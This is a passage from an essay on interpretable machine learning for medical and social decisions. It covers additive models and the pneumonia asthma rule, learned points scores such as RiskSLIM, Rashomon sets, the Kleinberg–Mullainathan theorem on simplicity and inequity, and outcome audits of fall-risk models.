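The steps are this small because features overlap. Suppose a table contains the same column twice. With full steps, the model would assign the whole effect to whichever copy came first, and the second would have a flat curve. With steps of 1 percent, the model alternates between the copies, and each ends up with almost exactly half the effect. The order of the columns then hardly matters, but a reader who looks at only one curve will see only half the effect.

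After training, the algorithm can discard the trees and keep each curve as a lookup table with one number per bin. It can then search the remaining errors for pairs of features that would improve the predictions, and add a table for each useful pair. It can also train on many random samples of the data and average the resulting curves. The spread between those curves shows roughly how far to trust each part of the averaged curve.

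A doctor can score a patient from these tables by hand. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe a model of this kind that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. Take an invented patient of 86 with a temperature of 41.6°C:

| Term | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 |
| Age, 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature, 41.6°C | about +1.00 |
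| All other terms, which we assume cancel out | 0 |
| Total | −0.847 |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^0.847), or 30 percent, compared with 10 percent at the baseline. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age table gives −0.27 instead of +0.35, and the risk falls to 19 percent. Unlike a post hoc explanation, these contributions are the numbers the model uses to calculate the risk.

The full pneumonia model has 56 terms, however, and the pair terms are harder to read than the curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses bicycle rental data to show why designers add them anyway. Rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but around midday on days off. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns and matches neither. An additive model with pair terms can capture the difference, but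 in this example it spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven surfaces, so no single plot shows the whole effect. The paper proposes drawing two curves for the hour, one for each kind of day. Participants in a 25-person study answered questions more accurately from plots like these than from the surfaces.

Caruana and colleagues also trained a much larger model, with 4,456 terms rather than 56, on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. Nobody can read that many terms, so they sort them by how much each one adds to a particular patient's risk. One patient's six largest terms were all drug doses, mostly for cancer or the side effects of its treatment, and together they more than tripled the odds of readmission. Such a list is accurate and would be useful to a doctor, but it leaves out thousands of terms that could still matter.

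### Learning a points score

Rudin prefers much smaller models, and cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven things at once. A points score is about the right size. Doctors estimate the risk of stroke with a score called CHADS₂, which gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose those points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents RiskSLIM, an algorithm that learns a score of this form from data.

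RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimize

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of features with non-zero points)

Here n is the number of people in the data, and sᵢ is person i's total, including a constant that everyone gets. The label yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part of the formula penalizes confident mistakes. Someone with a total of 2 has a predicted risk of 88 percent, so they add 0.13 to the sum if the event happens and 2.13 if it doesn't. The second part adds a fixed amount, C₀, for every feature in the score. If C₀ is 0.01, a feature stays in the score only if it lowers the average penalty from the first part by at least 0.01. The points must be whole numbers within a range, such as −5 to 5.

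A simpler method is to fit an ordinary regression and round its weights. If the weights are 3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, rounding gives 3, 0, 0 and 0, which drops three features that together contribute 1.2. Multiplying all the weights by 5/3 first, so that the largest becomes 5, keeps the small ones, which round up to 1. But then the totals are too large, and the model is overconfident about everyone unless someone recalculates the risk for each total. Jung and colleagues scaled and rounded weights for their bail score, which does little harm if a court only needs to rank defendants and choose a threshold. The overconfidence matters more when a doctor has to tell a patient the actual risk.

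RiskSLIM searches over the whole numbers directly. With ten features and points from −5 to 5, there are about 26 billion possible scores, so it can't test each one. Instead, it divides them into regions and calculates a lower bound on the penalty in each region. If that bound is higher than the penalty of the best score so far, it discards the region. When no remaining region could contain anything better, it has proved that its score is the best possible under the constraints. In one test with 20 features and 50,000 artificial cases, it found a good score in nine minutes but needed almost four hours to find the best one.

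The proof helps a designer work out why a score performs badly. A rounded score could perform badly because of the rounding or because the list had to be short, but with RiskSLIM the cause has to be the constraints or the data. Designers can also add their own constraints, such as allowing at most three age cut-offs or limiting how much the rate of positive predictions may differ between two groups. The proof covers only the training data, so if the labels are wrong, RiskSLIM will find the best possible score for predicting those wrong labels.

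Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounding methods on six datasets, including ones on rearrest, breast cancer and spam. With about five features, RiskSLIM had the highest AUC on five of the six. It also had the best *calibration* on five, meaning its predicted risks were closest to the observed rates. But RiskSLIM's points must be whole numbers, and each point multiplies the odds by 2.7, so a feature that raises the odds by only 50% must get either too many points or none.

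### Why a good simple model might exist

These algorithms can find the best model of a given form, but that doesn't guarantee the model is any good. Rudin's reason for expecting it to be good relies on the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose loss is within a small margin of the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Formally, the set contains every model f in some class with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε, where L measures loss on the data, f* is the best model in the class and ε is a margin the designer chooses.

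Noise makes the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well, larger. If patients with identical records can have different outcomes, even the best model will often be wrong, and chance will make good models harder to tell apart. In a test on 1,000 people, if the error rate is 25 percent, luck alone typically moves the result by about 1.4 percentage points, so the test can't separate two models that are one point apart. If the error rate is 1 percent, luck typically moves it by only 0.3 points. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measures how much the models in a Rashomon set differ. For each person, it takes the share *a* of models that classify them correctly, calculates 2*a*(1 − *a*), and averages the results. The average is zero if the models all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly on everyone, and it tends to rise when the labels contain random mistakes.

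A large Rashomon set, meaning a large set of models that predict about equally well, probably includes a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) treats models as points in a space, with similar models close together. If simple models are spread over the whole space, a large enough region almost certainly contains one. Dawes's flat maximum is a similar but narrower case, in which many different weights for the same inputs predict about equally well.

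This inference can fail in two ways. There may be so little noise that only a few models are nearly optimal, all of them complicated. Or simple models may be much less accurate than the good ones, however much noise there is. Suppose patients who take both of two drugs face the same low risk as patients who take neither, but taking either drug alone raises the risk by the same large amount. If half the patients take each drug, independently of the other, each drug looks harmless on average. An additive model without pair terms will therefore predict the same risk for everyone. Adding a term for the pair would fix this, but pair terms cannot describe a pattern that appears only when three features combine.

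*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a simpler model exists if certain assumptions hold, and notes that finding it may be harder than proving that it exists. The proofs define "simple" mathematically, for example as a polynomial of lower degree, so a nurse may not be able to read the simpler model.

Designers can get a hint in advance of whether a small model will match the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms, because similar results tend to go with a large Rashomon set. The AUCs on Caruana's pneumonia data were encouragingly close, from 0.843 for logistic regression to 0.857 for the additive model with pair terms. They varied more on the Charité's fall records, from 0.88 to 0.95, so there is less reason to expect a small model to do as well as the best one there.

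A large Rashomon set lets a hospital choose a readable model without losing accuracy. But if equally accurate models disagree about a particular patient, her treatment depends on which one the hospital happened to choose.

### The asthma rule

Caruana's best-known example began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

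The project was also testing a program that learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma. The team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk by Caruana. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

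The rule therefore correctly predicted what happens to asthmatics who get intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide who needed care would have sent asthmatics home. Caruana (2022) points out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under the usual treatment, but would need repair before doctors could use it to choose the treatment.

The rule learner had found this pattern, so the neural network surely had too. The team knew several ways to fix the problem, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for instance, the network would recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change the weight directly.

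About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 features and 1,542 deaths. The plot for asthma showed a lower predicted risk for patients who had it than for those who didn't, so anyone who looked could see the problem. Other plots showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care.

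Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed any of this. The asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted low risk for them would score well, and repairing it would probably make its test results slightly worse. This is a serious problem with judging models only by their measured accuracy. However, a doctor could also have found the fault without reading the model, by comparing its predictions for the same patient with and without asthma, if she had thought to try it.

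### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Removing it is easy because training centers every curve on zero, so the overall level of the predictions stays about the same. GAM Changer, an open-source tool for editing additive models, lets people drag, flatten or smooth part of a curve on a screen and see how the edit changes the model's performance.

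Choosing the new curve is harder. Removing the term gives asthmatics the same risk as otherwise similar patients, which the doctors would say is too low. To redraw the curve, an expert has to choose a number, because the hospitals rarely left asthmatics without intensive care and the data therefore can't supply one. The repaired part of the model then depends on the expert's judgment, like any other hand-written rule.

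Correlated features also make a model harder to correct. Suppose a dataset records both asthma and inhaler prescriptions, and nearly the same patients have both. Their extra care lowers their log odds of dying by 0.4, and training splits this effect between the two curves, −0.2 each. Flattening only the asthma curve removes half of the effect. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is worse, because the inhaler curve then absorbs the whole effect and drops to −0.4. The model would still treat asthmatics as it did before, but its plots would no longer include an asthma curve that reveals the problem.

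Overlapping curves can also have opposite effects. If asthma had −0.6 and inhalers +0.2, an editor who didn't look at the inhaler curve might raise asthma to +0.3 and give patients with both a total of +0.5, more than she intended. To help editors, GAM Changer shows which other features are correlated with the group an edit affects. An editor can also catch both kinds of mistake by checking the total for some real patients before and after the change.

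### Opaque features and plausible rules

A curve is clear only if the reader understands the feature it plots. In the pneumonia model, risk is high for very low and very high heart rates, as expected, but the curve between 40 and 120 is hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. For 91 percent of patients the data contained a zero, which meant that staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. A doctor who read the plot without knowing this could easily misunderstand it. Caruana and colleagues reply, reasonably, that they discovered the coding only because the plot looked odd, but they still had to go back to the data to find out what the feature meant.

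Reading a model can also give longer reasons than necessary. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether a patient is over 60, then checks every patient for fever and admits anyone who has one. A 70-year-old who reads her path will conclude that the hospital admitted her because of her age and her fever, when the fever alone was enough. *No silver bullet* argues that reasons people read off such models by hand can contain any number of irrelevant features. It proposes having a program compute a correct reason from which no feature can be dropped, which is quick for decision trees and ordered lists of rules. This solves the problem, but it means that a model meant to be understood by reading still needs an explanation tool.

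People may also believe a rule too readily once they understand its words. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, discuss twenty biases that could distort how people read learned rules. One is ignoring sample size. A rule right 90 percent of the time looks better than one right 80 percent of the time, even if the first rests on a tenth as many cases. They suggest writing "80 out of 100 films" instead of a percentage, since people make fewer mistakes with counts. Their evidence comes from general psychology, and they say researchers still need to test it on machine learning models.

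Readers may also be tempted to treat a curve as evidence of a cause. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement or a change of insurance explains the first jump, and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They also say that either jump could come from overfitting or correlated features, and that they can't tell which from the model. They defend the readable model by arguing that an opaque one may well contain the same jumps, and nobody would think to ask about them.

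I find that defense fairly convincing for strange patterns, but it helps less with familiar ones.

The project's doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. The team would probably have left an equally misleading rule in the model if it had matched the doctors' expectations, because it would have looked like confirmation.

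## The case for learning freely and checking results

Some economists, lawyers and philosophers put less faith in reading a model than Rudin and Caruana do. They would let an algorithm learn whatever predicts best and then evaluate it by auditing its outcomes. Anyone with access to an opaque model can rerun it on altered cases, test it on thousands of people, and retrain it if the results are bad, which nobody can do with a judge or a hiring manager.

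### Questioning a model and questioning a manager

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from how hard it is to prove discrimination. Suppose a company hires fewer women than men. A court has to work out what rule the managers followed and why, but the managers may lie or may not know themselves. In psychology experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but when asked why they hadn't helped, participants kept insisting that the other people had made no difference.

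An investigator can test a learned model much more precisely. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The *screener* gives each applicant a score, and the *trainer* uses past data to build the screener that best predicts a chosen outcome. The investigator can change one fact in an application and see whether the screener's score changes. She can also examine what the trainer was given. The gap between men and women might come from the chosen outcome, the features, a rule that uses sex directly, or a trainer that worked badly. It might also come from differences that arose before anyone applied, such as worse schooling.

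Changing one feature at a time would have exposed the pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers risk. Testing all 46 features this way on all 14,199 patients would take about 650,000 predictions, which is a small job for a computer, and would produce a list of the features that lower risk. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to notice that asthma didn't belong on the list. Faults that involve two features at once are harder to find, because 46 features make 1,035 pairs.

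Testing can also show that a model needs more information about groups. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able white students. An algorithm that uses race as an input can learn that Black students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. Without that input, it will treat the letters as equally accurate for both groups and predict grades that are too low for Black students.

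Kleinberg and colleagues also say that it is mathematically impossible to determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code. No single method can predict the behavior of every possible program, but a person can still read a four-line fall score and work out what it will do. Their practical argument doesn't depend on the impossibility claim.

The contrast with people is a little overstated, too. Researchers do query employers, by sending out made-up job applications that differ in one detail and counting the replies. This measures the average behavior of many employers, but it can't establish whether a particular manager turned down a particular applicant because of her race.

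The possible gains over human decisions are large. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of bail in New York which found that an algorithm could in principle jail 42 percent fewer defendants with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would benefit most. However, the two-input bail score also did better than judges, and a lawyer can check that score by hand. Doing better than people is therefore a reason to use some kind of model, but a court or hospital needs a further reason to prefer an opaque one, either that it predicts better or that simplicity itself does harm.

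### Accuracy and patients

The philosopher Alex John London applies the first of these reasons to medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out his case in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, though they disagree with him. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it.

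London draws the same conclusion about models. Suppose a readable model catches 90 of every 100 cancers and an opaque one catches 94, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses four more cancers in every hundred. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence of other benefits that make up for this. He accepts that such benefits might exist.

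Explanations that are easy to understand have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

One weakness of the comparison with aspirin is that aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital, while a learned model may depend on how one hospital treats its patients, as the asthma rule did. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* gives this as one of two reasons to worry about opaque medical models. Opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, and it can also make it harder for doctors and models to reach good decisions together.

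Hatherley and colleagues concentrate on the second. Doctors may not use a model they can't understand, and then its accuracy helps nobody. They may also want something other than accuracy. In one study, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious regions of an image for them to examine, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate. Even when doctors use an accurate model, patients benefit only if the doctors respond correctly to its output. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that preferring accurate black boxes could also be a lethal prejudice.

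This is a good objection to choosing models by AUC alone, but not really to judging them by their results. A hospital could give some wards the readable model and others the opaque one, and compare how many patients recover. If doctors ignore or misuse the opaque model, that will show up in the comparison. A review of the arguments, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

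London's argument also needs the opaque model to be more accurate, which Rudin denies for most tables of meaningful features.

### Readability as a means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a black box problem at all. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists several things people might want to understand, including the prediction, the workings that produced it, and the reasons that justify it. Krishnan argues that a neural network's calculations don't justify its answer, just as an account of firing neurons wouldn't justify a person's.

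The same gap exists in models that anyone can read. The patient with 14 points on the fall score can see that 6 of them came from a fall at home two months ago. That explains her total, but it doesn't show that such a fall deserves 6 points. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) describes the gap using the philosophy of action, which distinguishes a reason that moved someone to act from a reason that makes the action right.

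Krishnan's second argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. If so, they should ask directly how to avoid discrimination. Reading the model may help, but so may better data or an audit, and requiring every model to be readable makes one of these methods the goal.

Krishnan's first argument is weaker than her second. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) agree that scientists have no single notion of interpretation, but they propose one and separate it from explanation. Lipton's simulatability is also clear enough to apply to a fall score. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for dropping these concepts. Her second argument requires only that people can detect and correct discrimination by other means. It would be stronger if making a model simple sometimes caused discrimination.

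### A college that ignores essays

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that, under certain conditions, simplicity has exactly this kind of cost. Imagine a college with 200 applicants. Half belong to an advantaged group, A, and half to a disadvantaged group, D. Each applicant has a true score, f, which measures whatever the college cares about. It depends on their features but not on their group, so an A applicant and a D applicant with identical features have the same f. In this example the only feature is the admissions essay:

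| | Strong essay (f = 1) | Weak essay (f = 0.5) | Average f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Group D | 20 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 70 | 130 | 0.675 |

Group D is at a disadvantage because fewer of its members have strong essays, perhaps because their schools had less money. Formally, the ratio of A applicants to D applicants must rise with f. Here the ratio is 50/80, or 0.625, among applicants with weak essays and 50/20, or 2.5, among those with strong ones.

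To simplify its admissions, the college stops reading essays. A simplified score sorts applicants into *cells* and gives everyone in a cell the average f of its members. The college now has only one cell, so all 200 applicants score 0.675 and the college fills its places by lottery.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a ranking by two measures at each admission rate r, the share of applicants the college admits. *Efficiency*, V(r), is the average f of the admitted students. *Equity*, W(r), is the share of admitted students from group D. With one cell, efficiency is 0.675 and equity is 50 percent at every admission rate.

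### Simplicity gives the college a reason to use group membership

When the college read essays, it gained nothing from knowing an applicant's group, because a strong essay was worth 1 whoever wrote it. Without essays, group membership becomes informative, because the average A applicant is worth 0.75 and the average D applicant 0.60. A college that cares only about efficiency would therefore admit all of A first. With 100 places, this would raise efficiency from 0.675 to 0.75 and cut equity from 50 percent to zero. The 20 D applicants with strong essays would lose their places to 50 A applicants with weak ones.

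Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens whenever a score ignores group membership and puts people with different true scores in the same cell. Splitting every cell by group then improves efficiency and worsens equity. Because the ratio of A to D rises with f, the A members of any mixed cell have a higher average f than the D members. Splitting the cell therefore moves its A members up the ranking and its D members down. The gains in efficiency and losses in equity add up across all such cells.

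The effect can be strong enough to make group membership more useful than a real qualification. In another of their examples, an applicant is qualified if they have at least two of three skills. Suppose each A applicant has a 90 percent chance of having each skill, and each D applicant has a 10 percent chance. A college with places for half the applicants can check only one fact about each person. If it admits those who have a particular skill, 91 percent of its students will be qualified. If it admits everyone in group A, 97 percent will be qualified.

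Some evidence for this comes from outside the mathematics. Many American cities and states have stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records, to help people who have them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly where such policies took effect. A likely reason is that employers who could no longer ask began guessing from race who had a record.

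But this result doesn't clearly favor opaque models. Leaving out the essays creates the same incentive to use group membership in a neural network as in a short checklist, and the network makes this easier to do. A network given an applicant's postcode, school and hobbies can partly infer their group and lower the predictions for D, which a checklist without such features can't do.

### A better rule always exists

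Suppose the college instead finds the 20 strong applicants in group D, puts them in a cell of their own and leaves the other 180 applicants together. The first cell has an average f of 1. The second has an average of 115/180, or 0.64, and 44 percent of its members are from D. The college admits everyone in the first cell and then draws lots in the second. With 100 places, efficiency is (20 + 80 × 0.64)/100, or 0.71, and about 56 of the students are from D. The new rule does better than the lottery on both measures at every admission rate below 100 percent.

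Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an improvement like this exists for every *simple* score. They call a score simple if each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the rest open, such as "good grades, any essay," and at least one cell contains people with different true scores. For every simple score g, there is another score h such that

V_h(r) ≥ V_g(r) and W_h(r) ≥ W_g(r) at every admission rate r,

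and h is strictly better on both measures for at least one r. A college that chooses g therefore isn't trading efficiency for equity, because it could have had more of both.

The proof works by moving people between cells. If a cell contains both groups, the people with the highest f in it are above the cell's average, and some of them belong to D. Moving a few of these D members to a higher cell improves both measures. In a more general version of the theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan sometimes move the weakest A applicants down instead.

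The hardest case is a score whose mixed-value cells each contain only one group. At least one kind of A applicant must then score higher than D applicants with identical features. The proof moves some of the D applicants up, some of the A applicants down, or some of both into a new cell in between, depending on where the true score lies.

This step requires the ratio of A to D to rise all the way up the scale. A lower average for D isn't enough. In one counterexample, A has the higher average, 0.182 against 0.174, but more of the very best applicants are from D. At every value of the most important feature, D members are better on average than A members. Using group membership then helps D, and one simple score that uses it can't be improved on both measures. Anyone applying the theorem to real admissions or lending therefore has to check how the two groups compare at every level.

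### Ranking by the true score

It would be natural to suppose that the better rule is the true score itself, and that a college should just use the most accurate model available. The essay example shows otherwise:

| Rule | Efficiency, 20 places | Equity, 20 places | Efficiency, 100 places | Equity, 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (the simple score) | 0.675 | 50% | 0.675 | 50% |
| All of group A first | 0.75 | 0% | 0.75 | 0% |
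| Strong D applicants first, then a lottery | 1.00 | 100% | 0.71 | 56% |
| True score, with lots for ties | 1.00 | 29% | 0.85 | 38% |

Seventy applicants have strong essays, and 20 of them (29 percent) are from D. If the college admits 10 percent of its applicants by true score, about 6 of the 20 admitted will be from D, compared with 10 under the lottery. At every admission rate below 100 percent, ranking by f yields better students than the lottery, but fewer from D.

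Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this with a similar example, in which ranking by f is less equitable than a simple score at one admission rate, even when D applicants win every tie. They reply that the intuition that simple rules are fairer is still misleading, because some other rule beats the simple one on both measures. That is correct, but an ordinary learned model is trained to estimate f, not to find that other rule. Replacing a simple score with a more accurate opaque one could therefore reduce equity, and the theorem does not rule this out.

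The measure of equity is also open to question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan treat a higher share of group D among those admitted as at least as equitable, however high that share already is. With 20 places, the better rule admits only applicants from group D, although 50 people in group A wrote equally strong essays.

### Using group membership lawfully

The better rule in the example treats two people with equally strong essays differently because they belong to different groups. It has to use group membership because the essay is the only feature, and a rule based on essays alone can raise efficiency only by favoring strong essays, most of which come from A. Every case of the general proof also produces a rule that uses group membership. A rule that ignores it might improve on some simple scores, but the proof doesn't construct one.

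In the United States, this can be illegal. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that civil rights laws forbid *disparate treatment*, which includes favoring or penalizing people because of their race or sex, even when accurate statistics seem to support it. When they wrote in 2019, race-conscious affirmative action was still constitutional under narrow conditions. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so if A and D are racial groups, an American college could hardly adopt the better rule.

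Kleinberg and Mullainathan reasonably answer that the groups need not be racial. D could be applicants from poor regions or badly funded schools, and admissions offices already take such things into account. They add that lawmakers should know how much harm a ban on using group membership does, even if they decide to keep it. Their analysis suggests that the harm is greatest when the model is crude, because a model that included every relevant feature would gain no efficiency from using group membership.

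### Readable models outside the theorem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition of simplicity covers decision trees and models that leave out features, but not weighted sums, which make up most of the readable models in this debate. People with many different combinations of answers can get 14 points on a fall score, so they don't form a cell that fixes some features and leaves the rest open. An additive model such as an EBM can give nearly every person a different score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models. One difficulty is that a linear model's score for a group of people need not equal their average f.

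Their more general theorem covers some points scores, though. It applies to any way of sorting people into cells without using group membership, provided that each cell's score is the average f of its members. A points score qualifies if it doesn't use group membership and each total stands for the average outcome of the people who have it.

For the same reason, the theorem applies to some opaque models. If a college trains a neural network without the essays, applicants who differ only in their essays get the same prediction. However many layers the network has, it simplifies the true score by leaving out a feature. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that people simplify for many reasons besides readability, including the cost of collecting data. The harm they identify comes from treating different people as the same, so a readable model that uses the essays can avoid more of it than an opaque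 model that doesn't.

The better rule in the example admits D applicants with strong essays, then draws lots among everyone else. An admissions officer could explain it in a sentence, but it isn't simple under the paper's definition, because its second cell contains A applicants with any essay but D applicants only with weak ones. The theorem is a good argument against discarding useful information and assuming that the result will be fair, but a much weaker argument against requiring that people be able to follow the model.

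### What an outcome audit needs

An audit of results can test any kind of model, and it measures what happens to people. But the auditor needs trustworthy labels, enough people from each group, and access to the model.

Labels matter because an audit compares predictions with recorded outcomes, and the record may be biased. In the Japanese hospital that Toyabe studied, staff had reported only 14 of the 42 falls by men, but 109 of the 122 falls by women. Suppose a model predicted about half of the reported falls in each group, 7 for men and 55 for women. It would look fair in an audit, but if it missed all the unreported falls, it predicted only 17 percent of all the men's falls and 45 percent of the women's.

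Auditors can also check a model against the wrong outcome, as with an American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Kleinberg and colleagues call the choices people make about outcomes, features and training data the "Achilles' heel" of all algorithms. They want courts to examine those choices directly, which means reading a good deal about the model's design and data instead of its logic.

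An auditor also can't compare groups that nobody has recorded, and results for small groups are unreliable. With only 14 reported falls by men, chance alone would typically shift the share that a model catches by about 13 percentage points, so a model that really catches 50 percent of such falls could easily appear to catch 37 or 63 percent.

Even querying a model has limits when features overlap. If an auditor changes only a man's recorded sex in the Singapore fall model, his record may still include a proxy for sex, such as an operation on the male genitals. The model then scores a patient who couldn't exist, and an unchanged score wouldn't prove that it treats men and women alike.

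Finally, auditors need access to the model to run altered cases, and they usually need the training data as well to find out why it learned a bad rule. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require organizations to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. CK, the Austrian phone customer, had to go to court just to get an explanation of her own score, and she had no way to run the model on other people and compare the results.

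## What readability costs in accuracy on tabular data

London would accept an opaque model because it catches more cancers. Rudin replies that, on most tabular data with meaningful features, an opaque model wouldn't catch more of them. *Tabular data* have a row for each patient, defendant or loan and a column for each feature. The dispute is over whether, on such data, the best readable model an algorithm can fit predicts new cases as accurately as the best opaque one.

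People often confuse comparing readable and opaque models with comparing expert-written scores and models fitted to data. If a hospital replaces an old checklist with an opaque model and gets better predictions, it can conclude that fitting helped but not that opacity did, because a refitted checklist might have improved just as much.

### Three models on the same patients

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues made both comparisons on the same patients in the Johns Hopkins fall study. Using the same 18 items, the hand-written score had an AUC of 0.86. Refitting its points raised the AUC to 0.90, and giving up readability by using XGBoost raised it to 0.93. Adding the 22 facts from the health record raised each learned model's AUC by only 0.01.

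In 100 random pairs of one high-risk and one low-risk patient, the hand-written score therefore ranks about 14 pairs in the wrong order, the refitted score about 10, and XGBoost about 7.

The gain from using an opaque model looks larger under a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who are high-risk, and *recall* is the share of high-risk patients whom the model flags. The area was 0.77 for the hand-written score, 0.84 for the refit and 0.91 for XGBoost, so refitting the score and then switching to XGBoost each added 0.07. This measure gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where a hospital decides who gets scarce care.

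All these figures measure agreement with labels that reflect the care patients received. The learned models had those labels to fit, while the authors of the hand-written score were trying to predict falls. Part of the 0.04 may therefore come only from imitating the nurses more closely. The number of stays that each score put in its high-risk category gives a way to check:

| | Hand-written score | Refit, same 18 items | Refit, 22 more facts |
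|---|---|---|---|
| All 54,207 stays | 7,298 | 12,673 | 13,171 |
| 13,720 high-risk stays without a fall | 3,891 | 7,338 | 7,624 |
| 20,100 low-risk stays without a fall | 752 | 954 | 1,017 |
| 498 stays with a fall | 183 | 244 | 249 |

Judged by the labels, the fuller refit finds 3,733 more high-risk stays and raises only 265 more false alarms. But of the 5,873 additional stays it flags overall, only 66, or about 1.1 percent, involved a fall, compared with 0.9 percent of all stays. Nurses were already working to prevent falls among the patients who worried them, which hides some of the benefit, but these counts give little reason to expect that switching scores would prevent many falls.

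The gain in high-risk patients caught is also uncertain. At this cut-off, the fuller refit catches 56 percent of high-risk stays according to the table of patient counts, but 34 percent according to the text that accompanies the AUCs. According to the abstract, the refit would protect 35 more patients a week across the whole health system, but in the discussion the same number is for a single 500-bed hospital. The system-wide figure is more plausible, since 3,733 stays over 84 weeks is about 45 a week for all three hospitals together.

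Ganjkhanloo and colleagues give no such counts for XGBoost, so converting its extra 0.03 into a number of patients requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

### When 0.02 of AUC matters

Suppose the scores of high-risk and low-risk patients follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUC then determines how far apart the curves are, and the share of high-risk patients that the model catches is

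Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and z is how many standard deviations the cut-off lies above the low-risk average. If the hospital accepts false alarms for 5 percent of low-risk patients, z is 1.64. A model with an AUC of 0.91 then catches 60 of every 100 high-risk patients, and one with 0.94 catches 71. At a false-alarm rate of 33 percent, the models catch 93 and 96 of every 100, respectively.

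The same calculation shows what a smaller difference of 0.02 is worth:

| Low-risk patients wrongly flagged | High-risk patients caught per 100, AUC 0.90 | High-risk patients caught per 100, AUC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 37 |
| 5% | 57 | 63 |
| 10% | 70 | 76 |
| 30% | 90 | 93 |

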